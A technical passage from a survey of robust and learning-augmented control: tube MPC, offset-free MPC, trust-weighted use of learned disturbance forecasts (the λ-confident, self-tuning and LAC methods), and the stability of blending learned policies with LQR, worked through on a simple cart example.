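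Near the target, tube MPC acts as LQR. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, prove that once the state is inside the tube around zero, the best plan is to apply no input of its own, so only the feedback acts. From further away, the state converges exponentially to that tube. Tube MPC therefore holds the cart no steadier in the wind than LQR does.

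The tube's feedback does not have to be the LQR gain. With a gain of 1, the cart's tube has a radius of only 0.1, and the feedback still needs no more than 0.1 of the input. Raković and Mayne compute a nonlinear feedback that keeps the tube small. Even so, in their example the tube takes up half of both state limits, and the feedback takes 0.88 out of an available input of 2.4. The system in that example has position and speed as its state, with disturbances of up to 0.5 in each.

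Tube MPC can also cover model error, because the limits on the state and input also bound the error. If the cart's true input strength may be 10 per cent off, an input of at most 0.5 causes an unexpected movement of at most 0.05. A tube designed for pushes of up to 0.15 instead of 0.1 covers this, and the plan's limits become 0.757 and 0.35. This design treats the error as if it were always at its largest. *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025) instead lets A and B vary at every step within a known range of matrices and includes that range in the calculation of the tube.

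For nonlinear systems, the width of the tube is much harder to compute. *ADAPT*, by Harrison, Garg and colleagues, uses MPC to keep a robot on a path that a learned policy produced in simulation. The policy is trained on restricted states and actions to leave the MPC some control authority, and this restriction plays the role of the tightened limits. In simulations of a car and a two-link arm, the method earned 50 to 300 per cent more reward than using the policy directly. The proof bounds the deviation from the path but does not give the tube explicitly, so it cannot be used to certify that the robot avoids an obstacle.

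Scenario-based MPC, which Lawrence and colleagues prefer, needs no feedback designed in advance. It plans for several versions of the system at once and requires the same first input for all of them. This assures that the constraints hold only for those versions, so a disturbance that falls between or outside them may still push the system past a limit.

### Offset-free MPC

Under a steady push of 0.1, the cart with tube MPC comes to rest 0.162 from its target, as it would under LQR. Offset-free MPC removes this error by estimating the push, as in the LQR correction described earlier. It adds the estimate d to the model as a constant disturbance, computes the steady state and input that would hold the target despite d, and penalises deviations from these values instead of from zero. For the cart, the steady input is −d.

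*Postface to "Model Predictive Control"* (Rawlings and Mayne, 2012) refers to conditions that ensure zero offset in chosen variables. The designer has to choose because a single motor can generally hold only one variable exactly at an arbitrary target. Zero offset also requires a steady input within the limits, and the cart has none if the push exceeds 0.5.

While no limit is active, the cart's input is the same as with the LQR correction, u = −0.618x − d, and has the same drawbacks. Limits add another difficulty because they make the terminal set depend on the disturbance estimate. Suppose the estimate rises from 0 to 0.3. Holding the cart in place now takes 0.3 of the input, so only 0.2 remains for moving it against the wind, and the terminal set changes from |x| ≤ 0.809 to the range from −1 to 0.324. A plan ending at 0.6 that was valid one step ago no longer is, so the shifted plan no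 longer proves recursive feasibility. Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden, in *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information*, identify this loss of guarantees as the main difficulty when the model contains a persistent disturbance, and modify the terminal conditions to deal with it.

### Errors about the distant future

Once the prediction includes disturbances, some of them will be wrong. The damage depends on how far ahead the error lies. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, states the relevant property as a bound on how much the present input changes when one forecast φ replaces another forecast φ′:

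‖u(φ) − u(φ′)‖ ≤ Σ ρ(j) ‖φⱼ − φ′ⱼ‖

Here φⱼ is the forecast for j steps ahead, and the weights ρ(j) shrink exponentially as j grows. When no limits are active, the cart's weights are 0.618 × 0.382ʲ, or 0.618, 0.236, 0.090 and so on. They add up to 1, so if every forecast is wrong by at most 0.1, the input is wrong by at most 0.1. An error of one metre in the forecast for ten steps ahead changes the present input by only 0.00004.

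The same weights show how long a forecast needs to be. Leaving out the forecast for five or more steps ahead changes the cart's input by less than 1 per cent of the largest push.

When limits are active, the property requires that the cost curve upwards in every direction the limits leave open and that the active limits be independent of each other. Li assumes that both conditions hold for every state and every forecast. The vehicle 10 metres from the wall violates the second, because all four braking inputs are at their limit and the wall allows no other plan. Distant errors are harmless only while the system has some room to manoeuvre. This vehicle has none, so if the wall turns out to be one metre closer, the problem has no solution, however far ahead the error was.

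### When MPC itself fails

As a fallback, MPC has a weakness that LQR lacks, which is that it may produce no input at all.

The MPC problem can become infeasible after a disturbance larger than the design assumed. A single push of 0.3 does no harm to a cart near its mark, even with a tube designed for 0.1, because the controller replans from the new position. But if a gust leaves the cart at 1.1, the plan would have to start at 0.938 or beyond, which exceeds its limit of 0.838. The problem then has no solution, although full input towards the mark is obviously the right response.

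Soft constraints prevent this. The controller may exceed a state limit by a slack amount, which the objective penalizes heavily. The input limits stay hard, since the actuator cannot exceed them. In the example, a slack of 0.1 is enough, and the controller applies −0.5 as it should. In *Rollout Then Optimize*, Ghezzi, Reiter and colleagues recommend this relaxation to guard against solver failures caused by numerical problems, modelling errors and unknown disturbances. With a squared penalty, a small violation adds almost nothing to the objective, so the controller will slightly exceed a limit that it could have kept. A sufficiently steep linear penalty avoids this.

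The solver may also fail to finish in time, in which case the standard response is to use the next input of the previous plan. In tube MPC this preserves the guarantee as long as the controller still applies the feedback −K(x − z) to the latest measurement. This feedback takes almost no computation. Raković and Mayne prove that a single plan with its feedback respects the limits over the whole horizon for every admissible disturbance, and after that the terminal controller can take over. Without the feedback, deviations accumulate. On the system with A = 2, three successive pushes of 0.1 move the state 0.7 away from the plan.

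A solver can also stop early and return a suboptimal plan. The stability proof requires only a valid plan whose objective value is no higher than that of the shifted plan, which the solver can use as a starting point. *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) includes a version of this suboptimal MPC that is provably robust and practical for problems where finding the optimum would take too long.

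If there is no valid plan left, the last resort is LQR with its input clipped to the actuator's range. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026) compares clipped LQR with ordinary MPC and a tube-type MPC by simulating a two-wheeled balancing robot from 5,000 starting states. Each controller brought the same 58.48 per cent of the states into a small region where the paper proves convergence, so MPC did not widen the range from which the robot could recover. The comparison does not show that clipped LQR keeps state limits as well as MPC, because both MPC designs had soft state constraints and many starting states already exceeded the limits.

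### Computing time

Fici and colleagues' robot needs a new input every 10 milliseconds. For its four state variables and one input, LQR takes four multiplications and three additions. An MPC solver with their 20-step horizon needs thousands of operations per iteration, and the number of iterations varies with the state. The solver often needs more iterations when many limits are active, which is also when the fallback matters most.

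Ghezzi and colleagues run only one solver iteration per time step, and do part of it before the measurement arrives, starting from the state that the previous plan predicted. In a simulated quadcopter task, this took about half the time of a full solution, with nearly the same performance. They measured this on a laptop with an Intel Core i7 processor, so the absolute times do not carry over to a small flight computer. A designer has to compare the time step with the longest solve time on the actual processor, including in difficult states, rather than the average, because one late input can occur at the worst moment.

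### Choosing between LQR and MPC

| | LQR | Tube MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Information for the design | A, B, Q and R | The same, plus the limits, a horizon and a bound on the disturbance |
| Computation per step | One matrix multiplication | An optimisation problem whose solution time varies |
| Guarantee | A bound on the state in proportion to the largest push | State and input stay within their limits from every state where the problem has a solution |
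| Push larger than assumed | The bound grows in proportion while the input stays within its limits | The guarantee lapses, and the problem may have no solution |

The LQR and tube MPC guarantees both need a bound on the disturbance. LQR can run without one, and an engineer can work out the effects of a larger disturbance afterwards. Tube MPC needs the bound beforehand to set its tightened limits. A larger bound than necessary reduces performance throughout operation, but if the bound is too small, the guarantee may not hold.

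The competitive ratio from the LQR analysis applies to MPC only while no limit is active, because its proof relies on a cost that is quadratic in the input, and an active limit changes that. If the fallback often operates near its limits, the designer can therefore prove that the limits hold but has no comparable bound on the cost.

For the cart, clipped LQR keeps the same limits as MPC from the same starting positions, and it never misses a deadline. MPC is worth the additional work for systems like the braking vehicle, where the controller must act several steps in advance to keep a limit.

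## How much to trust a learned forecast of the disturbance

LQR and standard MPC compute their inputs as if future disturbances were zero. A learned forecast, such as a wind prediction or an extrapolation of a target's path, can replace that zero. The baseline's feedback is unchanged, and the trust weight λ sets how strongly the forecast corrects the input.

### The λ-confident law

The clairvoyant controller adds to the LQR input a correction computed from ψ(t), the weighted sum of present and future disturbances. Let ŵ(t) be the forecast of w(t), and let ψ̂(t) be the same sum with forecasts in place of the true values. In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues propose the λ-confident law

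u(t) = −K x(t) − λ (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀψ̂(t)

With λ = 0 this is LQR, and with λ = 1 it is the input that MPC would compute using the forecast as the true disturbance, with no limit active. Halving λ has the same effect as halving every forecast.

For the cart, the weights on the forecasts for successive steps add up to 1, as in MPC. So if the forecast is a constant push ŵ, the controller subtracts λŵ from the LQR input.

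### Why a wrong forecast leaves the linear loop stable

Substituting the law into the model gives

x(t+1) = F x(t) + w(t) − λHψ̂(t)

The forecast thus acts as another push and leaves F unchanged. If no push exceeds W and no forecast exceeds Ŵ, the cart ends up within 1.618(W + λŴ) of its mark. At full trust (λ = 1), a wrong forecast as large as the pushes can therefore double the LQR bound, but it cannot make the state grow without limit.

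Li remarks in the 2025 paper that a fixed λ may fail to stabilise the system. The result cited there is for a mixture of two policies' actions, where the learned part changes the feedback. It does not apply to a linear loop with a bounded forecast.

The designer can easily enforce the bound Ŵ by clipping the forecast to the range of plausible disturbances. Clipping also works for a forecaster that takes the cart's state as an input, because it prevents the forecast errors from growing with the state.

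A wrong forecast is more serious when the actuator has a limit. With A = 2 and an input of at most 1, the system cannot return to zero once the state is more than 1 away from it. If the forecast is a steady push of −0.5 but there is no actual push, a controller that fully trusts the forecast adds 0.654 to the input to counter it. Starting from zero, the state moves to 0.65, 0.90, 1.00 and 1.04, at which point even the largest input cannot bring it back. With λ = 0.5, the state settles at 0.53. For an unstable system, the designer must therefore check that the forecast's correction leaves enough input for the feedback to stabilize the system.

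The argument also requires correct matrices A and B. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) gives a competitive-ratio bound for MPC when the linear model is uncertain.

### The cost of a wrong forecast

By the excess-cost identity from the LQR analysis, the λ-confident law costs more than the clairvoyant optimum by

Σ (ψ(t) − λψ̂(t))ᵀ H (ψ(t) − λψ̂(t))

Suppose the cart is under a steady push w and the forecast is s·w. A value of s = 1 is then a perfect forecast, and s = −1 has the right size but the wrong direction. The cart settles at a distance of 1.618w(1 − λs), and the ratio of its cost to the clairvoyant cost is

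1 + 2.618(1 − λs)²

| Forecast | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (s = 1) | 3.62 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| Twice too large (s = 2) | 3.62 | 1.00 | 3.62 |
| Zero (s = 0) | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 3.62 | 6.89 | 11.47 |
| Five times too large (s = 5) | 3.62 | 6.89 | 42.89 |

The forecast lowers the cost as long as λs is between 0 and 2. At full trust (λ = 1), the forecast can be up to twice the size of the actual disturbance before it raises the cost, and at half trust (λ = 0.5), up to four times. A forecast in the wrong direction raises the cost at any positive λ.

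No fixed λ above zero has finite robustness, because the ratio grows with s². *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that use predictions, makes the same point about random mixtures, which lose their worst-case bound if they give any weight to a prediction-following algorithm that has none. Clipping the forecast limits the absolute cost but not the ratio, which is still infinite when a false forecast moves a cart that could have stayed at its mark at zero cost.

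### A bound for any linear system

Theorem 2.2 of Li and colleagues extends this to any linear system and any sequence of forecasts. It measures the forecast error by

ε = Σ ‖ψ(t) − ψ̂(t)‖²

and bounds the cost ratio, with OPT for the clairvoyant cost, by

1 + 2‖H‖ · min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/c , 1/c + λ²Σ‖ψ̂(t)‖²/OPT }

OPT is at least c·Σ‖ψ(t)‖², where the constant c depends on A, B, Q and R. The first expression in the minimum follows from splitting ψ − λψ̂ into λ(ψ − ψ̂), the part due to forecast error, and (1 − λ)ψ, the part due to distrust. The second assumes no relation between ψ and λψ̂, so it holds however bad the forecast is. The factor 2 comes from the inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖².

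The largest valid c for the cart is 0.146. Under the steady push with a reversed forecast at full trust, the first expression gives a ratio of 21.9, and the second gives 11.47, which is exact. At λ = 0, the bound is 6.2 and the actual ratio is 3.62. If the forecast is perfect, the first part of the split is zero and the factor 2 is unnecessary, so the consistency is at most 1 + ‖H‖(1 − λ)²/c, which for the cart is again 1 + 2.618(1 − λ)².

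The value of ε depends on the timing of forecast errors as well as their size. An error that stays the same from step to step contributes five times as much to the cart's ε as an error of equal size that changes sign every step, because constant errors accumulate in ψ̂ while alternating errors largely cancel. Training a forecaster to minimise the ordinary squared error penalises both equally.

Even ε does not determine how useful a forecast is. In the table, a forecast of zero and a forecast of twice the true disturbance have the same ε, since each is wrong by w at every step. The zero forecast is useless, but the doubled one gives the optimal cost at λ = 0.5. *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control* (Lin, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a forecast by its prediction power, the reduction in control cost from making the best use of it rather than ignoring it. Prediction power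 depends on how the forecast and the disturbance vary together, and the paper shows that even a weak dependence between them can bring considerable gains.

Suppose the cart receives random pushes that are independent from step to step, and the forecasts have the same variance as the pushes and a correlation of 0.5 with them. Fully trusting the forecast gives an average cost of 1.62 times the variance, no better than LQR. At λ = 0.5 the cost is 1.32 times the variance, which is 18 per cent lower. The best λ here equals the correlation, which the designer rarely knows in advance.

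### The threshold rule

Li and colleagues first consider a simple way to adjust trust in the forecast during operation. After each step, the controller uses the model to work out the actual disturbance and adds the size of the forecast error to a running total. The controller relies fully on the forecast until the total reaches a threshold, and from then on uses only the baseline.

A perfect forecast never triggers the switch to LQR, so the consistency is 1, while a bad forecast triggers it early. If the forecasts are bounded, the extra cost before the switch is also bounded, and the cost ratio approaches that of LQR over a long task with persistent disturbances.

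The weakness is that the total never decreases. Suppose the cart's forecast is consistently 10 per cent too small. Full trust would be only 2.6 per cent worse than the clairvoyant optimum. But the total reaches a threshold of 10w after 100 steps, and the cart then switches to LQR, with a ratio of 3.62, for the rest of the task. Its average ratio over 1,000 steps is 3.36, so the rule loses nearly all the benefit of a very good forecast. A higher threshold only postpones the switch and allows more damage from a bad forecast.

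Other algorithms that use predictions have the same defect. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, discuss brittle algorithms, whose performance drops sharply after a small prediction error. To fix this in one-max search, the problem of choosing when to accept a price, they require good performance for every forecast within a tolerance of the truth, not just exact ones. A threshold on the average error per step would be a similar change here.

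### The self-tuning rule

Li and colleagues' second method estimates λ from past data. At each step it chooses the value that would have given the lowest excess cost so far:

λ(t) = Σ ψᵀHψ̂ / Σ ψ̂ᵀHψ̂

Both sums run over past steps, and the controller computes ψ and ψ̂ using only disturbances and forecasts up to step t − 1. The calculation is a least-squares fit of the actual disturbances to the forecasts, weighted by their effect on cost.

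For the cart under a steady push, the formula gives λ = 1/s. This weight exactly corrects a forecast that is twice the true size (λ = 0.5) or reversed (λ = −1). But the analysis of the rule assumes that λ stays between 0 and 1, which the algorithm does not enforce. A designer who wants the proven bound has to clip λ to that range, so the reversed forecast gets a weight of 0 and the cart falls back on LQR.

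Clipping λ gives up the benefit of correcting a consistently wrong forecast, but it prevents dangerously large corrections. If the forecasts have so far been a hundredth of the actual pushes, the formula gives λ = 100. If the forecaster then outputs a realistic value of one metre per step, the controller applies a correction of about a hundred metres. When λ is clipped to at most 1, the earlier bound of 1.618(W + Ŵ) holds however λ varies.

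A second assumption is that the denominator grows at least in proportion to the length of the task. This fails if most of the forecasts are zero, in which case the few nonzero ones determine λ.

Under these assumptions, the competitive ratio is at most

1 + O(ε)/(1 + Ω(ε)) + O(μ_Var)

O and Ω denote upper and lower bounds up to constants. The second term levels off as ε grows, so even an arbitrarily bad forecast adds only a limited amount to the ratio. The last term, μ_Var, measures how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over the task, and it can be large when a forecaster stops working partway through. Suppose the cart's forecast is perfect for 100 steps and reversed afterwards. After m reversed steps, the rule gives about λ = (100 − m)/(100 + m), so λ takes another 100 steps to reach zero. Over those steps, the rule's cost averages 6.2 times the clairvoyant cost, compared with 11.5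 times for full trust and 3.62 times for LQR. After 1,000 good steps, λ would take another 1,000 to reach zero.

The underlying reason, according to *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, is that λ cannot depend on the actual error unless that error is observable before the decision. A controller can observe past errors, but these help only if future errors resemble them.

### More than one source of disturbance

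A single λ also works poorly if the disturbance has several sources and the forecaster predicts only some of them well. *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions* (Li, Liu and Yue, 2024) models the disturbance as a mixture of hidden components, such as steady air flows and less predictable raindrops acting on a drone. The paper's policy, DISC, learns online how much to trust the forecast and has a worst-case competitive ratio.

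Separating the components can lower the cart's cost ratio. Suppose two steady sources each push the cart by 0.5w, and the forecast is correct for one and reversed for the other. The two forecasts sum to zero, so no single λ has any effect and the cost ratio stays at 3.62. With a weight of 1 on the first forecast and 0 on the second, the controller cancels half of the push and the ratio falls to 1.65. This reduction depends on identifying the components correctly, and Li notes that the analysis of this approach needs additional assumptions to keep the confidence parameter stable.

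### Learning-Augmented Control

The methods so far assume a linear system without limits. Learning-Augmented Control (LAC), from Li's 2025 paper, puts the trust weight inside MPC and applies to nonlinear systems with constraints. At each step the controller receives forecasts for the next k steps and also has a nominal value for each, normally zero. The MPC problem then uses

λ × forecast + (1 − λ) × nominal value

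as its prediction of the disturbance. The weight acts on the prediction before the optimisation, so the resulting input always respects the actuator limits.

To choose λ, LAC uses the exponentially shrinking weights ρ(j) that describe how strongly the forecast for j steps ahead affects the present input. The error of the forecasts made at time t, as a function of λ, is

ξₜ(λ) = (Σ ρ(j) ‖λεⱼ + (1 − λ)ε̄ⱼ‖)²

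where εⱼ is the error of the learned forecast for j steps ahead and ε̄ⱼ the error of the nominal value. The controller cannot compute this at time t, because it learns the last of the errors only k steps later. It therefore uses a delayed gradient step:

λ(t) = λ(t−k) − β ξ′ₜ₋ₖ(λ(t−k)), clipped to the range from 0 to 1

where ξ′ is the derivative with respect to λ and β is the learning rate. Because each value builds on the one k steps earlier, the procedure amounts to k separate estimates of λ that take turns.

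LAC's gradient step responds to the latest errors, so a long run of good forecasts does not delay its response as it does with self-tuning. Li's experiments use k = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values and pushes of one metre, the cart's λ falls from 1 to 0 within 35 steps of the forecast's reversal, however long the forecast had been good. Over the first 100 steps after the reversal, LAC's cost averages about 4.8 times the clairvoyant cost, compared with 6.2 times for self-tuning when the reversal follows 100 good steps.

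However, the speed depends on the size of the disturbance. The gradient is proportional to the square of that size, so with pushes of 0.1 metres the same fall takes about 3,500 steps. The designer therefore has to choose β to suit the expected disturbances or scale the errors before the update.

### What the LAC bounds establish

Li first bounds the excess cost by the accumulated ξ, then shows that the delayed updates do almost as well as the best fixed λ in hindsight. The guarantee is limited because it compares the updates with a single fixed λ. If a forecast is right for half the task and reversed for the other half, the best fixed λ is zero, and the guaranteed bound is no better than roughly that of the nominal controller.

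The result for general systems is a competitive ratio of at most 1 + 2√ζ + ζ, with

ζ = (3S² + 2)(ℓ/OPT) · (γ²ρ(k)²T + ϖ + 4S²γ²√(Tk + k²))

Here S is a bound on the sum of the weights ρ(j), ℓ measures how sharply the cost curves, γ is the largest distance between two possible disturbances, and T is the length of the task. The first term in the second bracket is the price of looking only k steps ahead, and the last is the price of learning λ. The middle term,

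ϖ = ‖ε‖²‖ε̄‖² / (‖ε‖² + ‖ε̄‖²)

depends on the forecasts. The vectors ε and ε̄ collect the errors of the learned and nominal forecasts over the whole task, and the norm includes the weights ρ. The term is zero for perfect forecasts and never exceeds ‖ε̄‖², the value for the nominal forecast alone.

Li presents ϖ as the smallest total error that any fixed λ can achieve. That is correct only if the two error vectors are orthogonal, so that errors in the forecast are unrelated to errors in the nominal value. If the learned forecast is always zero, the two vectors are equal and every λ gives a total error of ‖ε̄‖², but the formula gives half of that. If the forecast is always twice the true disturbance, the true minimum is zero, but the formula still gives ‖ε̄‖²/2. Doubling the ϖ term makes the theorem's bound valid, because the true minimum is never more than 2ϖ by the triangle inequality. This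 changes the constant but not how the bound depends on the errors.

The bound is very loose even without this correction. For the cart under a steady push, it allows a worst-case ratio of about 67, compared with 3.62 for LQR alone. The learning term also shrinks slowly. With k = 5 and pushes of one metre in either direction, the cart's task must last more than three million steps before this term adds less than 1 to ζ. The theorem therefore shows that the cost stays bounded as the forecast gets worse, but the bound is too loose to use in a design specification.

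For linear systems with quadratic costs, Li replaces ϖ with a formula that allows for correlated errors. The formula minimises over all values of λ, but LAC clips λ to between 0 and 1. For a reversed forecast, the minimum is zero, at λ = −1, so the theorem would imply a cost close to the clairvoyant optimum over a long task. LAC cannot achieve this, because the best it can do is ignore the forecast, which gives the LQR cost. Restricting the minimum to λ between 0 and 1 corrects the theorem.

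A second version of the linear bound limits the ratio for forecasts of any quality and does not include the self-tuning variation term μ_Var. It requires the number of steps with a nonzero disturbance to grow faster than √(T log T). The proof also requires the clairvoyant cost to grow that fast, which the first condition does not guarantee if the disturbances shrink towards zero.

Li's proof that the linear bound is tight compares LAC only with other ways of weighting the same forecast, because it starts from the excess-cost formula for the λ-confident law. It does not establish Li's claim that no online policy can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. A controller that also uses past disturbances can do better. For example, under a steady push, LQR with an estimate of the last push lowers the cart's long-run cost to the clairvoyant level without a forecast. The lower bound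 also requires as many independent inputs as state variables. With fewer inputs, it only shows that the ratio is at least 1.

### Keeping the limits with an untrusted forecast

Li proves that the MPC problem in LAC always has a solution, but the proof depends mainly on the assumption that if an input keeps the system within its limits under one possible disturbance, it does so under all of them. This is reasonable when only the input is limited. A position limit violates it, since an input that keeps the cart just inside its limit under a push of −0.1 takes it outside under a push of +0.1.

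Tube MPC can fill this gap, but if the plan includes the weighted forecast λŵ, the tube must cover the difference between λŵ and the actual push. With pushes and forecasts of at most 0.1, the cart's tube radius grows from 0.162 at λ = 0 to 0.324 at λ = 1, and the plan's position limit falls from 0.838 to 0.676. The designer can avoid this extra tightening by using the forecast only in the objective and applying the tightened constraints to a plan that assumes no disturbance. The forecast then affects which safe plan the controller chooses, but the guarantee on the limits does not depend on λ.

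### Robot-tracking experiments

Li and colleagues test self-tuning on a robot that must follow an unknown path in a plane. Li uses the same kind of robot to compare LQR, MPC with full trust in the forecast, self-tuning and LAC. The robot's state is its position error and velocity, and the input changes the velocity. The target moves along a looping curve that combines a large, fast circle with a smaller, slower one. The cost is the squared position error plus the squared input. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the forecasts cover five steps.

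The first test adds artificial errors to perfect forecasts, with error sizes from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1 and five runs at each size. MPC does well when the errors are small, but its cost rises quickly as they grow. LQR ignores the forecast, so its cost stays level. The costs of self-tuning and LAC are close to MPC's when the errors are small and close to LQR's when they are large.

In the second test, Li attacks the forecasts. They are perfect for the first third of the run. In the middle third, Li adds an error of size 4 at two out of every five steps, and the attack stops in the final third. LAC has the lowest total cost of the four, 22.9 in the paper's normalised units. During the attack, its λ drops almost to zero, while the cost of MPC rises sharply. Li calls MPC unstable here, but with a linear model and a bounded forecast error, the feedback keeps the state bounded unless the input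 reaches its limit.

Two features of the attack make it easier for LAC than many real failures would be. First, the forecast errors are large enough to be obvious. The target moves about half a unit per step, and even if the error of 4 is spread evenly over the five forecast steps, each forecast is wrong by 1.8, more than three times the true disturbance. Second, the attack repeats every five steps, which is the same as LAC's delay. Under the published update rule, two of the five alternating estimates of λ therefore receive only corrupted forecasts, and the other three receive only accurate ones. An attack with a period of four or seven steps would give each estimate both kinds of forecast and be a harder test.

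In a third experiment, Li applies the same kind of attack to a one-dimensional nonlinear model of a robot arm whose state must stay within 0.2 of zero. LAC has lower cost peaks and a steadier λ than self-tuning, which needs a linear approximation of the arm. The arm has a state limit and an additive disturbance, so it does not meet the assumption behind the feasibility proof, and the evidence here comes only from simulation.

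All these methods depend on learning the true disturbance after a delay, which is possible with a forecast because the next measured state shows how wrong the forecast was. Li lists using direct action advice from an external policy as an open problem for LAC. Such a policy outputs only an action, and the next state does not show which action would have been best.

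## Blending the actions of a learned policy and the baseline

A policy that outputs only actions can still share control with the baseline if the controller applies a weighted average of the two actions:

u(t) = λ π(x(t)) − (1 − λ) K x(t)

Here π(x) is the learned policy's action and −Kx is the LQR action. This blend changes the feedback law, unlike the λ-confident law for forecasts.

This does little harm on the cart. With the earlier faulty policy, which outputs 0.2x, the blend multiplies the distance by 0.382 + 0.818λ at each step, so the cart is stable as long as λ is below 0.76. The blended factor always lies between those of the two controllers, so blending two stable linear controllers cannot make the cart unstable, although it can make a system with more state variables unstable.

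### Two stable controllers with an unstable blend

Take a system with two state variables and B = I, so that each variable has its own input. Let the baseline and the learned policy give the closed-loop matrices

F₁ = [0.5 4; 0 0.5] and F₂ = [0.5 0; 4 0.5]

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so each controller is stable alone. Under the baseline, the second variable adds four times its value to the first, but the first has no effect on the second, and the deviation dies out. Under the learned policy the influence runs the other way. The even blend has both influences at half strength:

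½F₁ + ½F₂ = [0.5 2; 2 0.5]

Its eigenvalues are 2.5 and −1.5. Each variable now enlarges the other, and a state of (1, 1) becomes (2.5, 2.5) and then (6.25, 6.25).

The blended system has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 4√(λ(1 − λ)), where λ is the trust weight, so it is unstable for every λ between 0.016 and 0.984, and giving the learned policy even 2 per cent of the weight destabilises it.

In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues prove that almost every baseline has this weakness. They assume at least two state variables, as many inputs as state variables, and an invertible B. Under these assumptions, for any baseline gain with F ≠ 0 and any λ strictly between 0 and 1, some second linear gain stabilises the system on its own but makes the blend unstable. Much as in the example, if one variable influences another under the baseline, they give the second controller a strong influence in the opposite direction.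 A journal version, *Certifying Black-Box Policies With Stability for Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), restates the result.

The condition F ≠ 0 is slightly too weak, because the theorem fails for baselines whose F is a multiple of the identity, F = γI, which the proof also leaves out. The blend's eigenvalues are then λμ + (1 − λ)γ, where μ is an eigenvalue of the other loop. Each is a weighted average of two numbers smaller than 1 in size, so it is also smaller than 1 in size. With one state and one input, F is a single number and therefore always a multiple of the identity, so the theorem does not apply to the cart.

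Most machines have fewer inputs than state variables, so the theorem does not cover them directly. With two state variables and one input, any blend of two stabilising linear gains is also stabilising, because the stability conditions are linear inequalities in the gain. With three state variables, a blend can be unstable. If one controller puts all three eigenvalues at 0.8 and the other puts them at −0.8, the even blend has a pair of eigenvalues of magnitude 1.39. Blending can fail because the set of stabilising controllers is not convex, as *System-level, Input-output and New Parameterizations of Stabilizing Controllers, and Their Numerical Computation* (2019) notes.

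Blending is safe if both controllers shrink the same quadratic measure xᵀPx from every state. The blended next state lies between the next states that the two controllers would produce on their own, so the measure shrinks there as well, even if the blending weight λ changes at every step. But a designer can rarely verify this decrease for a neural network over the whole state space.

### Blends without a global guarantee

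Engineers have nevertheless used blends successfully, mostly to make training easier. *Hybrid reinforcement learning control for a micro quadrotor flight*, by Yoo, Jang and colleagues, adds the full LQR action to a learned policy's action. LQR lets the drone fly reasonably well from the start, and learning corrects LQR's shortcomings. In simulation, the learning algorithm alone needed 18 rounds of training to follow a circle. A real 32-gram drone with LQR support finished learning by the second round. The method has no stability theorem. With a linear learned policy, the reason is that the learned gain adds to the LQR gain, so training can move the total to any value, including values that make the drone unstable.

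Zhang and Capel (2020), in *LEOC*, let the weight depend on the state. In the terms used here, their trust weight is

λ(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + d(x))²

where d(x) is a scaled squared distance from the target. LQR acts alone at the target, and the learned policy takes over further away. The weight is flat at the target, so the blend has the same linear approximation there as LQR and is locally stable.

The guarantee does not hold far from the target. With d = x² and the faulty policy above, the cart returns if it starts within 1.01 metres of the target and drifts away if it starts farther out. The reported gains also come from the region where LQR dominates. On a pendulum, the learned policy alone settled with an average error of 1.79 degrees, while the blend settled with practically none. When Zhang and Capel varied physical parameters from 50 to 500 per cent of their training values, the blend did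 as well as the linear controller, but every run started near the target. The design suits a task that needs precision at the end of a manoeuvre, but it is a poor safeguard against a bad policy because it gives LQR less weight far from the target, where it should give it more.

### A trust weight that only falls

Li and colleagues instead start with full trust and lower it during operation. The weight begins at 1. At each step the controller computes a candidate λ′ from past data and sets

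λ(t) = min{λ′, λ(t−1) − α}

where α is a small fixed step. If λ′ is zero or negative, or the previous weight is no larger than α, the weight becomes 0 and stays there. It stops falling only if the state is exactly zero. Otherwise LQR has sole control after about 1/α steps at the latest.

The candidate λ′ comes from a least-squares fit similar to the self-tuning rule for forecasts. The fit compares the learned policy's departures from LQR with the departures that the observed model errors would have justified. It is only an approximation because the optimal actions are unknown. The stability proof relies on the forced decrease, so it holds for any λ′.

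The proof has two main conditions. The first concerns the model error f(x, u), which must be zero at the target and have a Lipschitz constant C_ℓ, meaning that a change in state and input changes f by at most C_ℓ times the size of that change. With the constants C and ρ from the LQR bound, the condition is

C_ℓ < (1 − ρ) / (C(1 + ‖K‖))

This is the earlier condition ρ + C·L < 1, where L = C_ℓ(1 + ‖K‖) because the LQR input also changes with the state. For the cart, C_ℓ must be below 0.382. The second condition requires the learned action to differ from the clairvoyant one by at most ε‖x‖, where ε can be large. The policy's error must therefore vanish at the target.

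Under these conditions the state converges to zero at the rate

γ = ρ + C·C_ℓ(1 + ‖K‖)

which is the rate of LQR alone. The learned policy affects only the constant in front, but that constant can be enormous. Take the cart with an exact model and the faulty policy that outputs 0.2x, and let the fixed step alone lower the weight. With α = 0.1 the distance grows to 1.4 times its starting value before it shrinks. With α = 0.01 it grows to 11 times, and with α = 0.001 to about ten billion times. All three runs satisfy the theorem. A designer who wants to keep a good policy for longer therefore has to accept a much larger excursion if the policy turns out to be bad, unless λ′ detects the problem first.

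The bound on the competitive ratio is

(1 − λ)·CR + O(1/(1 − 2‖R + BᵀPB‖ε/σ)) + O(C_ℓ‖x(0)‖)

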